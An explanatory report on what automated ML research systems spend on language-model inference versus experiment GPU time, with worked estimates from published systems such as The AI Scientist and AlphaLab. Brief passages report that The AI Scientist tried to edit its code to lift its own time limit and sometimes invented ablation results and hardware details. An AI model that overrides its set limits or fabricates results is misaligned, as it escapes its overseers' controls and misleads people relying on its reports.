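# What automated machine-learning research systems cost: language-model inference versus experiments

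## What does an automated research system spend compute on?

An automated machine-learning research system is a program in which language models do the work of a researcher. They propose an idea, write the code to test it, start the experiment, interpret the results and, in some systems, write the paper. The models usually work as agents, which means that they run code or other tools in a loop and use the results to decide what to do next. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that staff at the leading AI companies now delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems.

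An automated research system uses computing power, or compute, for two things. *Researcher inference* is the compute used to run the language models that propose, code, analyse and write up research ("inference" means running a trained model rather than training one). *Experiment compute* is the compute used to train, evaluate or time the models or programs under study.

### One cycle of the research loop

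*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents what it calls the first fully automatic framework for going from a research idea to a finished machine-learning paper. A person supplies a template, a small working program that trains a simple model. One template trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare in a few minutes. A language model then brainstorms research ideas around the template and scores each for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. It searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and drops any idea too close to existing work. Up to this point, the system has spent compute only on researcher inference, apart from some database queries.

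Coding also counts as researcher inference. Aider, a coding assistant that runs on a language model, plans a list of experiments and edits the template to carry out the first. Running the program trains a small model, which uses experiment compute. If the program crashes or exceeds its time limit, the system sends the error message back to Aider, which repairs the code and tries again, up to four times. A failed run therefore uses GPU time and also requires tokens for the repair. After a successful run, Aider reads the results, takes notes in the style of a lab journal and plans the next experiment, for up to five rounds.

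From there to the end, the work is almost all researcher inference, and none of it trains a model. Aider writes a plotting script and fills in a conference template section by section, with one round of self-criticism per section. Up to 20 rounds of literature search supply the references, and another pass cuts repetition. A reviewer agent then scores the paper. In the set-up that Lu and colleagues tested on real conference submissions, this agent combined five reviews and five rounds of self-reflection.

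The time limit on each run helps keep experiment compute small in this design, but it did not always hold. Sakana AI, the company behind the system, describes a run in which the experiments took too long and the system tried to edit its code to extend the limit instead of making the code faster.

*Deep Researcher Agent* (Zhang, 2026) explicitly marks the same alternation for an agent that runs deep-learning experiments around the clock. The table gives Zhang's figures for a 24-hour cycle with about eight hours of training. Tokens are the word-like units of text that a language model reads or writes.

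| Phase | What is running | Duration | Model calls | Tokens | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | Language model | 5–10 min | 3–5 | ~15,000 | $0.05 |
| Execute | Language model, then training | 10–20 min | 5–10 | ~25,000 | $0.08 |
| Monitor | Training | 6–8 h | 0 | 0 | $0.00 |
| Reflect | Language model | 5–10 min | 2–3 | ~10,000 | $0.03 |

Once training starts, the agent makes no language-model calls until the run ends. Ordinary operating-system checks, every 15 minutes by default, confirm that the process is alive and the chip is busy. Zhang compares this with an agent that asks a language model for a progress check every five minutes. The polling agent would use about 602,000 tokens and cost $1.60 a day, ten times the $0.16 total for the phases in the table. (The paper's headline figure of $0.08 a day is the bottom of its range. Its introduction puts a naive polling agent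 at over $50 a day, which its own breakdown does not support.) Because an agent's design can change spending on researcher inference tenfold while the experiments stay the same, a ratio between the two kinds of spending describes a particular system rather than machine-learning research in general.

Zhang's agent must also complete a dry run, typically two training steps, before each real launch. These dry runs use a little experiment compute to save more, and they caught faults in 18% of planned experiments.

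### Tokens, GPU-hours and the inference share

Providers of language models charge by the token. The *API cost* of a piece of work is the list price of the tokens it uses, which includes the provider's margin. Some researchers pay by subscription instead. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which used coding agents to search for interpretable prediction models, generated about 70 million tokens in its final experiments. It gives the price of replicating the part that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as three months of a $100 monthly subscription. That $300 is not an API cost, so dividing it by a GPU bill would not give the ratio of API cost to GPU cost.

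The compute used by experiments is usually measured in *GPU-hours*. A GPU-hour is one hour's reservation of a graphics processor, the chip that does most machine-learning computation, whether it is busy or idle. The value of a GPU-hour depends on the chip. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports about 2,400 GPU-hours on a shared cluster with several generations of chip, so no single rental price fits the total. For Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, the calculations below use a standard rate of $2 per GPU-hour unless otherwise stated.

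The *inference share* puts the two sides together:

inference share = researcher inference ÷ (researcher inference + experiment compute)

Compute spending in this section is measured in dollars unless another unit is given. Suppose a hypothetical agent spends $3 on tokens for each experiment, and each experiment takes two GPU-hours at $2 an hour. Experiment compute costs $4, the total is $7, and the inference share is 3/7, or 43%. If the same GPUs cost $4 an hour, the inference share falls to 3/11, or 27%, even though the agent does the same work.

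The share of compute that goes to the research agent can depend on whether it is measured in time or tokens. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), a researcher agent, Claude Opus 4.6, edits a pipeline in which a second language model writes strategies for players in simulated social dilemmas. The second model is part of what the agent is studying, so its tokens count as experiment compute even though they come from language-model inference. Over 12 runs, the researcher agent took 25.6 of 62.2 hours, or 41% of the time. Yet each of its iterations used roughly 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, compared with 5,000 to 10,000 for one evaluation of the pipeline. With one evaluation per iteration, the agent would account for between 83% and 95% of the tokens.

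Elapsed time can also mislead in the other direction. Zhang estimates that training takes up 90–99% of a typical experiment cycle, but this doesn't show what the remaining minutes cost. In some systems, language-model inference and experiments overlap. *Athanor* (2026), a system for research on post-training (the further training a language model gets after its initial training), lets several agents start jobs with a command that returns immediately, so they can keep reading results and planning while the jobs run.

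### Three families of system

Published systems fall roughly into three families, which differ in how much language-model work surrounds each experiment.

*End-to-end pipelines*, such as The AI Scientist, go from research idea to written paper without human steps in between. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes another, with six agents. One forms ideas by combining two existing papers, another turns them into detailed plans, and Claude Code carries out the plans on rented compute. When an experiment fails, a revision agent chooses whether to change the idea, change the hypotheses or ask another language model for advice. In *PaperClaw* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the number of experiments depends on the results. The system extends a map of hypotheses only from measured results, and starts writing once they support the idea. In all these systems, much of the language-model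 work, such as literature search, drafting and review, involves no experiments, which raises the share spent on inference, other things equal.

In *evolutionary code search*, a language model rewrites programs, an evaluator scores them, and the best become starting points for the next round. The system does not write a paper. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known example. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure and applies it to computation on encrypted data. A human programmer supplies instructions, a first version of the code and an evaluator. The system samples earlier programs from a database and passes them to language models, which propose modifications. It compiles and scores each new program, and returns only correct programs with top scores to the database. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) adds that the model's answer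 consists of reasoning followed by search-and-replace edits to a parent program, so one call can produce a complete new candidate (a program that the system submits for evaluation) without rewriting the whole file.

This design links spending on experiments to spending on inference. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), an account of AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, reports that every evaluator has a fixed time budget, so total processor hours grow in direct proportion to the number of language-model calls. If each candidate takes one call costing *p* dollars and uses its full allowance of *h* hours on hardware at *r* dollars an hour, inference accounts for *p*/(*p* + *hr*) of the total cost. This share depends on the time budget but not on the number of candidates. The evaluators in these searches ran on ordinary processors (CPUs), so experiment compute is not always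 measured in GPU-hours.

The remaining family is *agents that run long series of training experiments*. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch repository is a minimal version. According to *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026), its agent works unattended overnight, repeatedly changing some training code, running an experiment of fixed duration, keeping or discarding the change based on the result, and recording the outcome. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) applied a similar loop to three public training recipes and improved all of them, using both crashes and scores to inform later proposals.

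Zhang's agent belongs in this group, and so does the one in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research*, which worked for about ten weeks and submitted around 150 training jobs. Its median substantive run took about two and a half hours, but a few multi-day runs on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset, made up most of the long tail. An agent that makes no model calls while it waits uses no more tokens in three days than in three hours. Long runs therefore lower inference's share of the total cost, and a few of them can account for much of the bill without this being visible in an average per experiment.

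### Why the split matters

If AI systems come to do essentially all the work of human machine-learning researchers (mature research automation), a company with a fixed stock of chips will have to divide them between running AI researchers and running the experiments those researchers design. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) model AI research as having two inputs, cognitive labour and research compute. The number of AI researchers is the effective compute for inference divided by the amount one copy needs. A company that uses too many chips for researchers will have more ideas than it can test, while one that uses too few will run many badly chosen experiments. How much full automation would speed up research depends on this split and on how far better thinking can substitute for more experiments. Economic models express that substitutability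 as a single number.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run about 20 million automated researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. They divide the tokens OpenAI can generate in a day, on the order of 10 trillion, by 500,000, which they take as a researcher's daily output. The 500,000 figure comes from a benchmark in which language models worked on AI research tasks for up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's systems and that all of OpenAI's inference capacity would go to research. It doesn't cover how much compute these researchers would have for experiments. If the workforce became a thousand times larger and experiment compute stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as much of it as now.

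Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as a major obstacle to rapid progress on fixed hardware, but one with plausible workarounds. Abundant AI labour could remove bugs before a run starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop each one once the important result is clear. More efficient algorithms would also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, but the supply of compute was also growing then, and the GPT-4 result covers only certain properties of one model. Chan and colleagues warn that experiments using little compute may reveal little about what works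 at ever larger scales, and Forethought accepts that the workarounds could be slower than simply having more compute.

AI companies have not published the figures that would help settle how their research spending divides between inference and experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the inputs to AI research as human researchers, experimental compute and the inference compute used for research. It cites rough estimates for the first two, but for the share of spending that goes to inference, its entry under existing data reads "No data available." Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, say that better estimates of the returns to research effort require this breakdown, and they ask policymakers to consider making companies report it. For now, the public evidence comes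 mainly from published systems, and most of these come with only partial spending figures.

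## How is the split worked out from published figures?

Papers on automated research rarely give an inference share, but many publish token counts, API bills, GPU-hours or run lengths. The share follows from these once each quantity has a price:

researcher inference = (input tokens × input price) + (cached tokens × cached price) + (output tokens × output price)

experiment compute = GPU-hours × rental rate

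Input tokens are the text a model reads, and output tokens are the text it writes. Cached tokens are input that the provider has already processed and stored, and providers charge much less for them. This lowers the cost of running agents, which send their history back to the model with every call.

### From token counts to a ratio per experiment

*DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a simulated biobank for testing AI scientists, reports enough data to check the token formula. Over 60 episodes, Claude Opus 5 used 39.35 million input tokens and 2.06 million output tokens. At list prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the input cost $196.77 and the output cost $51.40. The total, $248.17, matches the published API cost to the cent.

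Caching can change the calculated inference cost severalfold. In *AIPROVER*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that translate mathematical proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check them. One agent, running on Claude Opus 5, read 2,882 million tokens from the cache at a tenth of the input price, wrote 210 million to the cache at 1.25 times the input price, and produced about 100 million output tokens. The bill was $5,267. It would have been about $18,000 if all input tokens had been charged at the full input price. If a paper gives total input tokens but not the cached portion, readers can therefore only estimate the cost within a wide range. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) applies no cache discount, so its figures are standardised estimates, probably above what a user would pay.

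Dividing both sides by the number of experiments makes campaigns of different lengths easier to compare:

ratio per experiment = token cost per experiment ÷ (GPU-hours per experiment × rental rate)

inference share = ratio ÷ (1 + ratio)

A ratio of inference cost to experiment cost of 1 means that inference makes up 50% of the total, and a ratio of 3 means 75%. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), where coding agents try to rebuild published biological AI tools, the mean attempt cost $10.32 in API charges and $10.74 in GPU time, so the ratio is 0.96 and inference's share is 49%. This average covers four agents, and the split differs between them. On ProteinMPNN, a protein-design model, inference's share was 61% for Claude Opus 5 and 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

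### A worked example: AlphaLab

*ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Morgan Stanley that takes a dataset and a goal and runs a research campaign without human help. Its agents explore the data, write and check the evaluation code, then run up to 50 experiments on four H100 GPUs. A Strategist agent proposes the experiments, and Worker agents write the code, submit the jobs and analyse the results. In the "speedrun" campaigns, each experiment trains a language model of under 100 million parameters for 20 minutes on one H100, and the goal is to predict unseen text as well as possible.

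A speedrun campaign cost about $120 in API charges with Claude Sonnet 4.6, $150 with GPT-5.2 and $200 with Claude Opus 4.6. These figures exclude GPU time, because the experiments ran on the company's own machines. Across all the research domains, a campaign took 12 to 48 hours on the four H100s. Hogan and colleagues value that time at roughly $100 to $600 per campaign, using cloud prices of $2 to $3 per GPU-hour.

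With $150 of API cost, the two ends of that range give very different answers:

- $150 ÷ ($150 + $100) = 60%
- $150 ÷ ($150 + $600) = 20%

Fixing the price at the standard rate of $2 per GPU-hour narrows the range only a little, to between 28% and 61%, because most of the uncertainty is in the number of hours. Hogan and colleagues put a typical campaign at about 40 hours. That is 160 GPU-hours, or $320, which makes inference's share 32%. Each experiment costs $3 in tokens and $6.40 in GPU time, a ratio of 0.47.

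The inference share of the cost should rise as a campaign continues. Hogan and colleagues report an average API cost of $3 to $4 per experiment, with early experiments below the average and late ones above it. Each time the Strategist runs, it reads the current leaderboard, recent experiment reports and a "playbook" of lessons learned, which together grow roughly in proportion to the length of the campaign. If it runs at a steady pace, the total it reads grows with the square of the number of experiments, so doubling the campaign would roughly quadruple that part of the bill. The cost of a 20-minute training run stays the same throughout. Hogan and colleagues do not give a cost series that would show how fast the inference share rises.

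The API figure is also uncertain. The Opus campaign used 116.9 million input tokens and 1.5 million output tokens. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) lists April 2026 prices of $5 and $25 per million for the preceding version, Opus 4.5. At those prices the campaign would have cost $622 with no caching and $96 if every input token had come from the cache, so partial caching probably explains the reported $200. The GPT-5.2 figures are harder to reconcile. The main campaign used 84.3 million input tokens and cost about $150, but repeats of its experimental phase used 74 to 97 million each and cost only $50 to $70. That phase accounts for 97–98% of a campaign's tokens, so a repeat should cost nearly as much as a whole campaign. Using $60 instead of $150 would reduce the API share of a 40-hour campaign's cost from 32% to 16%.

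### Sources of error

In many papers, "cost" means API cost alone. The conclusion of the AlphaLab paper gives the cost of automating the experimental cycle as $150–200 per campaign but does not mention that GPUs are extra. A reader who took that figure as the total would attribute all the spending to inference. Fewer papers record GPU use but not token use. *MatHarness* (2026), a research system for computational materials science, used about 970 GPU-hours but kept no central record of tokens. Its estimate of at most a few tens of dollars for language models is based on the cost of single calls, the most expensive of which was about $0.006. At $5 per million input tokens, $0.006 buys only 1,200 tokens, so the estimate would be too low if many calls included long histories.

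Idle GPU time can affect the split more than anything else in the calculation. Fifty AlphaLab speedrun experiments of 20 minutes each need 16.7 GPU-hours of training, about a tenth of the 160 that a 40-hour campaign reserves. Workers may repair a failed experiment twice, but even if every experiment ran for its full time on all three attempts, the total would be 50 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, 16.7 GPU-hours cost $33, and counting only those hours raises the inference share from 32% to 82%. The 32% figure is right for someone who rents four H100s for the whole campaign, while 82% is closer for someone on a shared cluster, where other people's jobs use the idle time. This report counts reserved hours wherever a source gives them, so its experiment costs include some GPU time spent waiting for agents to think.

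*Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) models how idle time affects the cost of a GPU-hour. For an eight-GPU server costing $285,000, it estimates equipment and hosting at $2.40 per busy GPU-hour, assuming the GPUs are busy 70% of the time. The estimate is $1.90 at 90% and $3.40 at 50%. Each figure is about $1.70 per GPU for each hour of ownership, divided by the fraction of time in use.

Leaving out failed runs tends to understate inference costs by more than experiment costs, because a program that crashes in its first minute uses little GPU time, but an agent must still write it, read the error and attempt a repair. With GPT-5.2, 17 of 45 AlphaLab speedrun experiments produced no valid measurement, compared with one of 37 for Opus 4.6. The API cost per experiment was $3.33 for GPT-5.2 and $5.41 for Opus. Dividing the same spending by valid experiments only gives $5.36 and $5.56, so GPT-5.2's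 apparent saving almost disappears.

Papers also differ in how much exploratory work they count. The seven campaigns in AlphaLab's token table add up to about $1,240, while API spending on all experimental runs, including repeats and tests with parts of the system removed, came to about $2,500. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026), in which agents wrote the weights of neural networks by hand, includes an estimate for exploratory runs in its total of about $17,500 at API list prices. The $83.38 reported in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) is more exact because it comes from logs, and it includes pilots and a crashed launch. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) counts the whole reservation of 48 Nvidia H200s for about 20 days, or about 23,040 GPU-hours, including failed attempts, discarded output and idle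 periods. A figure for successful runs alone would measure only the cost of repeating the final result once the method is known.

These sums leave out human work. The inference share measures only compute, but any claim about what automated research costs should include human hours too. Hogan and colleagues found during manual review that one AlphaLab campaign had produced suspiciously good forecasts, probably because information had leaked into the input data. They estimate that about one campaign in five would benefit from a person redirecting the Strategist, and recommend a brief check every 15 to 20 experiments, which means two or three checks per campaign. If three checks took half an hour each and the researcher's time cost $100 an hour, they would add $150, as much as the API bill.

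Finally, inference's share of the dollars can differ from its share of the hardware, because list prices include the provider's margin and the same work can have more than one price. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can tell when someone is evaluating them, prices the same number of tokens at $9,011 on the ordinary list and $4,505 with the standard discount for batches, which the provider can process later. Halving AlphaLab's $150 would lower the inference share for a 40-hour campaign from 32% to 19%. GPU rental also includes a margin, but the standard rate of $2 is not far above the $1.70 ownership cost implied by the model in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, at least for the server it describes. If API margins are larger, dollar figures overstate the fraction of hardware that goes to inference, but outsiders can't calculate by how much without knowing the providers'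 own costs.

### The price of a GPU-hour

Recent papers use very different hourly prices for an H100. *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026), which gives agents two hours to speed up a language-model server, uses $1.99, the price at the specialist provider Runpod. Jana and colleagues use $6.88, the price at Amazon Web Services (AWS). Most of the gap reflects the type of provider. In September 2026, *AquiLLM* (2026) found on-demand prices of $1.99 to $3.49 at Runpod, compared with $6.88 at AWS and $6.98 at Microsoft's Azure.

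Prices also depend on the terms of the contract. *Spotlight* (2026) averaged June 2026 prices from AWS, Google and Azure and got $10.08 for machines on demand but $2.87 for "spot" machines, which the provider can take back at short notice. Quotes also go out of date, and *CaRL-EM* (2026) gives no date for its figure of about $3.93 for an eight-GPU AWS machine. It uses $4 as a market average across four providers.

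The table applies these prices to an AlphaLab speedrun campaign with $150 of API cost. It shows inference's share of the cost when counting either the 160 reserved GPU-hours or the 16.7 hours of scheduled training.

| Price per H100-hour | Basis | Share, reserved hours | Share, training hours only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.99 | Runpod, in *INFERENCEBENCH* | 32% | 82% |
| $2.87 | Average spot price, in *Spotlight* | 25% | 76% |
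| $4.00 | Market average, in *CaRL-EM* | 19% | 69% |
| $6.88 | AWS on demand, in *AIPROVER* | 12% | 57% |
| $10.08 | Average on-demand price, in *Spotlight* | 9% | 47% |

The same campaign can thus have an inference share of 9% or 82%, depending on the price and the method of counting hours, neither of which has anything to do with how the system works. Comparisons between systems need to use the same price and method for each.

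The standard rate of $2 is at the low end of the market. *GISTBench* (2026) puts spot and reserved H100s from specialist providers at about $2 to $3 in May 2026. A low rate reduces the estimated cost of experiments, so the inference shares calculated with it are near the top of the plausible range. Converting a share to another rate involves multiplying the experiment cost by the new rate, dividing by two, and recalculating the share. At the AWS price of $6.88, an inference share of 50% becomes 23%, and a share of 90% becomes 72%. The choice of rate has much less effect on the share for systems that spend nearly everything on inference than for those with balanced spending.

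### When the experiment runs a language model

GPU bills can include inference as well as experiments, because some researchers run their own language models. Jana and colleagues reserved two H100s for three days to test agents on an open-weight model, and charged each system the same $990.72 however much of the time it used. Those GPUs ran the model that wrote the proofs, so the charge is researcher inference. *DrugTargetWorld* lists an API cost of zero for self-hosted models and puts their cost in a GPU column, at $2.50 an hour. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) adds the rental of an H200 for its own reasoning model to the API charges for the outside models it calls, and both are inference costs.

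In *INFERENCEBENCH*, by contrast, the H100 runs a language model whose speed the agent is trying to improve, so this counts as experiment compute. The classification depends on whether the model is doing the research or being studied. A language model that scores the results is part of the evaluation, so it also counts as experiment compute. Papers sometimes leave it out. For example, *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* omits the charges for using GPT-5.5 as a judge.

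*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* uses a researcher agent and, in its experiments, a second model that writes strategies for simulated social dilemmas. The agent took 41% of the elapsed time, but the paper names it as the dominant cost in money. Both can be true because the agent's tokens were mostly context, which is quick to process but still costs money. Language models write text much more slowly than they read it, and the second model's writing took up 86–97% of the experiments' time.

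The paper gives no dollar figures, but its token counts allow an estimate. Each evaluation made two or three calls to the second model, with about 2,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens per call. If that model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its prices matched the $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens listed for its predecessor, an evaluation cost 6 to 9 cents. The agent's 50,000 to 100,000 context tokens per iteration would cost 25 to 50 cents at Opus prices, if each token was billed once. On these assumptions, the inference share is between 75% and 90%.

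The published times cast some doubt on those counts. An evaluation took 22 minutes on average, nearly all of it spent on two or three calls. At 1,500 output tokens per call, the second model would have written at most about four tokens a second, which is very slow. Retries may explain part of this. The counts may also leave out tokens from extended thinking, the long reasoning that both models did before answering. The researcher agent set thinking budgets of 10,000 to 32,000 tokens. If the provider billed thinking as output, 11,000 to 30,000 thinking tokens per evaluation would make the agent and experiment costs equal. The agent's bill could also be higher than the estimate, because it may have been charged for reading the same context several times. The agent may well have cost more than the experiments, but the published counts do not establish by how much.

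## What do systems that write whole papers spend?

The best-known cost figure in automated research is the $15 per paper that Lu and colleagues reported for The AI Scientist in August 2024. It appears to cover language-model tokens but not the GPUs that ran the experiments. With GPU time added at the standard rate of $2 an hour, experiments account for 39% to 95% of the total cost, depending on which language model the system used.

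### The first AI Scientist

Lu and colleagues tested the system on three templates. The first trains small diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise, on two-dimensional shapes. The second trains a small language model to predict text one character at a time. The third studies "grokking", in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. They ran each template with four different language models as the researcher, for 12 runs in total. Each run started from one or two seed ideas, generated another 50, and took about 12 hours on a machine with eight H100s, which is 96 GPU-hours, or $192.

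The paper puts the total cost of each run at about $300 with GPT-4o, $250 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $120 with Llama 3.1 405B and $10 with DeepSeek Coder. These totals almost certainly count only API charges, because $10 would pay for 96 GPU-hours only if each hour cost about 10 cents. The $10 may not even cover all the tokens. A GPT-4o agent reviewed the finished papers at 25 to 50 cents each, so the reviews for one DeepSeek run, which produced 36 papers, would have cost $9 to $18. The totals are also rounded, since each model has the same figure for all three templates even though Sonnet completed nearly twice as many papers on one as on another.

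The table adds $192 of GPU time to each run and combines the three runs for each model.

| Language model | API cost per run | Inference share | Papers from three runs | API cost per paper | API and GPU cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $300 | 61% | 45 | $20.00 | $32.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $250 | 57% | 83 | $9.04 | $15.98 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $120 | 38% | 72 | $5.00 | $13.00 |
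| DeepSeek Coder | $10 | 5% | 90 | $0.33 | $6.73 |

The experiments used the same templates and had roughly the same hardware for the same time. Inference's share of the cost falls from 57% with Sonnet to 5% with DeepSeek because DeepSeek's tokens cost much less. DeepSeek's papers also had lower average review scores than Sonnet's on every template, and often lacked sections or results.

Lu and colleagues put the cost at $10 to $15 per paper by dividing a run's total by the number of papers. Only two of the 12 runs fall in that range, both with Sonnet. Over all 12, API charges come to $2,040 and GPU time to an estimated $2,304, so inference accounts for 47% of the total. The runs produced 290 papers, so each cost about $7 in tokens and $8 in GPU time. That adds up to $15, but the original figure left out GPU time. The GPU estimate fits the paper's statement that most of the experiments ran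 on one eight-H100 machine over a week, since 12 runs of 12 hours take six days.

### Were the experiments really negligible?

Lu and colleagues say API charges for coding and writing made up most of the bill. They call the cost of the experiments "negligible" and attribute this to the limits they set to keep spending down, but a GPU bill of $192 is not negligible next to $250 for tokens.

The difference probably comes from counting hours in use instead of hours reserved. According to a footnote, the experiments were very small and did not use the GPUs heavily, so they would probably have taken about as long on cheaper chips. If experiments made up 5% of a Sonnet run's cost, they would have cost $13, the price of 6.6 H100-hours, or 7% of the time reserved.

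The number of experiments gives a rough idea of how long the GPUs were in use. At up to five experiments per idea, 50 ideas could need 250. If each experiment used one GPU for five minutes, the total would be 21 GPU-hours, or $42, and inference with Sonnet would be 86% of the cost. Five minutes is an assumption, and the full language-modelling template probably takes longer because it trains on the Shakespeare text three times and adds two other datasets. For the rest of the 12 hours, the GPUs would have been idle while language models wrote code and papers. Some of the delay came from the providers, which often limited how fast the researchers could send requests. "Negligible" may therefore be a fair description of the experiments' cost on a shared cluster, but not for someone who rents the whole machine.

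The runs reserved much less GPU time than the limits on experiments allowed. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the system by much the same team, gives a limit of two hours per experiment. Five experiments at that limit would take ten hours per idea, but the runs reserved less than two GPU-hours per idea. If every idea had used its full allowance on one GPU, a 51-idea run would have cost $1,020 in GPU time, and inference with Sonnet would have made up 20% of the total. The experiments cost little mainly because the templates train very small models.

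Lu and colleagues write that the results often lack the rigour and depth of a normal conference paper because the system runs so few experiments per idea. For example, it has difficulty making fair comparisons between models of different sizes or running times. An early writing prompt told the system always to include ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to see which ones matter. When it had not run any, it sometimes made up a whole table of results. The researchers then told it to report only results it had observed. They also warn that the balance of costs may change with larger experiments or in other scientific fields.

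The system's papers are unreliable evidence of what it spent. In one that Lu and colleagues examined in detail, the system wrote that it had used Nvidia V100s, an older chip, when the experiments ran on H100s. It had no information about its hardware, so it guessed. Faulty code can also create costs beyond GPU time and tokens. In one run, an experiment saved a copy of its model at every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. In another, the code kept relaunching itself until a person intervened.

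### What failures add to the cost of a paper

The cost of a run includes ideas that fail, so the cost per paper is the average cost per idea divided by the fraction of ideas that become papers. Sonnet's runs cost about the same on all three templates, so nearly all the variation in its cost per paper comes from the number of papers it finished.

| Template (Sonnet runs) | Ideas | Judged novel | Experiments completed | Papers | API cost per paper | API and GPU cost per paper |
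|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 51 | 49 | 38 | 38 | $6.58 | $11.63 |
| Grokking | 51 | 47 | 25 | 25 | $10.00 | $17.68 |
| Language modelling | 52 | 50 | 20 | 20 | $12.50 | $22.10 |

Almost all of the ideas that Sonnet failed to turn into papers were lost at the experiment stage, where the coding assistant could not turn them into working programs. Every idea that got through its experiments became a paper. On language modelling, 30 of the 50 ideas judged novel failed this way, compared with 11 of 49 on diffusion. The higher failure rate nearly doubled the cost per paper on language modelling.

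Many of GPT-4o's attempts failed later, after more of the money had been spent. Over its three runs, 69 ideas completed their experiments but only 45 became papers, largely because the model had trouble with LaTeX, the typesetting language for scientific papers. If all 69 had become papers for the same total spending, the API cost per paper would have been $13 instead of $20. An idea that the system rejects as unoriginal incurs only the API cost of generating and checking it.

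Failures raise the cost per paper, but they change the inference share only if they divide compute between inference and experiments differently from successes. The published totals are too coarse to show whether they did. Writing takes many model calls, so a run with 38 papers should use more tokens than one with 20, but the published total for each is about $250.

A finished paper may still have little value. Yamada and colleagues later repeated the cost table with slightly lower counts of papers that compiled (37, 19 and 25 for the Sonnet runs, and 269 in all). They also scored the papers with a newer automated reviewer. The top score among Sonnet's diffusion papers fell from 6 to 4. A 6 is roughly the average that human reviewers give accepted papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The highest new score on any template was 5, a borderline accept. If only papers of that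 standard count, the cost of each is far above $15. The number of such papers can't be worked out from the published averages and maximum scores.

### An independent test

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the system without its developers' involvement. They wrote their own template, which trains a simple recommendation algorithm on a small set of film ratings, and asked the system for ideas that would save energy. GPT-4o added ten ideas to the two they had written. Five of the 12 failed because of coding errors, and the other seven became manuscripts. The OpenAI bill was $42, or $6 per manuscript.

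That figure leaves out the university cluster, which ran the experiments on ordinary processors. Its cost was probably small. One manuscript reports a training time of about 116 seconds, and at that speed, five experiments for each of the 12 ideas would take just under two hours. Even at $2 an hour, they would cost less than $4, and inference would account for over 90% of the total. Retries after crashes would add time, but the experiments would have to take more than ten times as long to match the token bill.

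Beel and colleagues' independent test cost $6 per manuscript, while the API cost of GPT-4o's original diffusion run was nearly $19 per paper. Part of the gap comes from token costs, which were $3.50 per idea in the independent test and $5.88 in the original run. The rest comes from completion rates, as 58% of ideas became manuscripts in the independent test and 31% did in the original run. The independent test's lower cost per idea is consistent with its simpler experiments and with how little code the system wrote. The system's first round of changes added 8% to the template on average, and later rounds added much less.

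Human labour cost more than either kind of compute. Beel and colleagues spent five hours on installation, about 15 hours writing the template, and about ten more thinking of seed ideas, reviewing outputs and refining results. Excluding installation, that is about 3.6 hours per manuscript, most of it by an undergraduate. At $20 an hour, the labour would cost $71 per manuscript, about 12 times as much as the tokens. Much of this cost is fixed, since one template can be used for any number of ideas. Lu and colleagues generated many more papers from each template, so they may have spent much less time on preparation per paper.

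Beel and colleagues estimate that an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours to produce a comparable manuscript, which would cost $400 to $800 at the same wage. The system looks like a bargain if its manuscripts are worth having, but the evidence for that is weak. Four of the seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers, and the system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven. One experiment was supposed to compare four values of a setting but used the same value throughout. Anyone relying on the results would have to check the code, which would add to the human hours.

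### The template-free version

A second version, from 2025, writes its first program itself instead of starting from the human template. It then improves the program by tree search, trying several changes, keeping the promising ones and branching again from those. Yamada and colleagues divide the experiments into four stages. The first ends when a basic prototype works. The second adjusts hyperparameters, the settings that control training. The third carries out the main research plan, and the fourth runs ablation studies. The last two stages each continue until they have used up their allotted budget.

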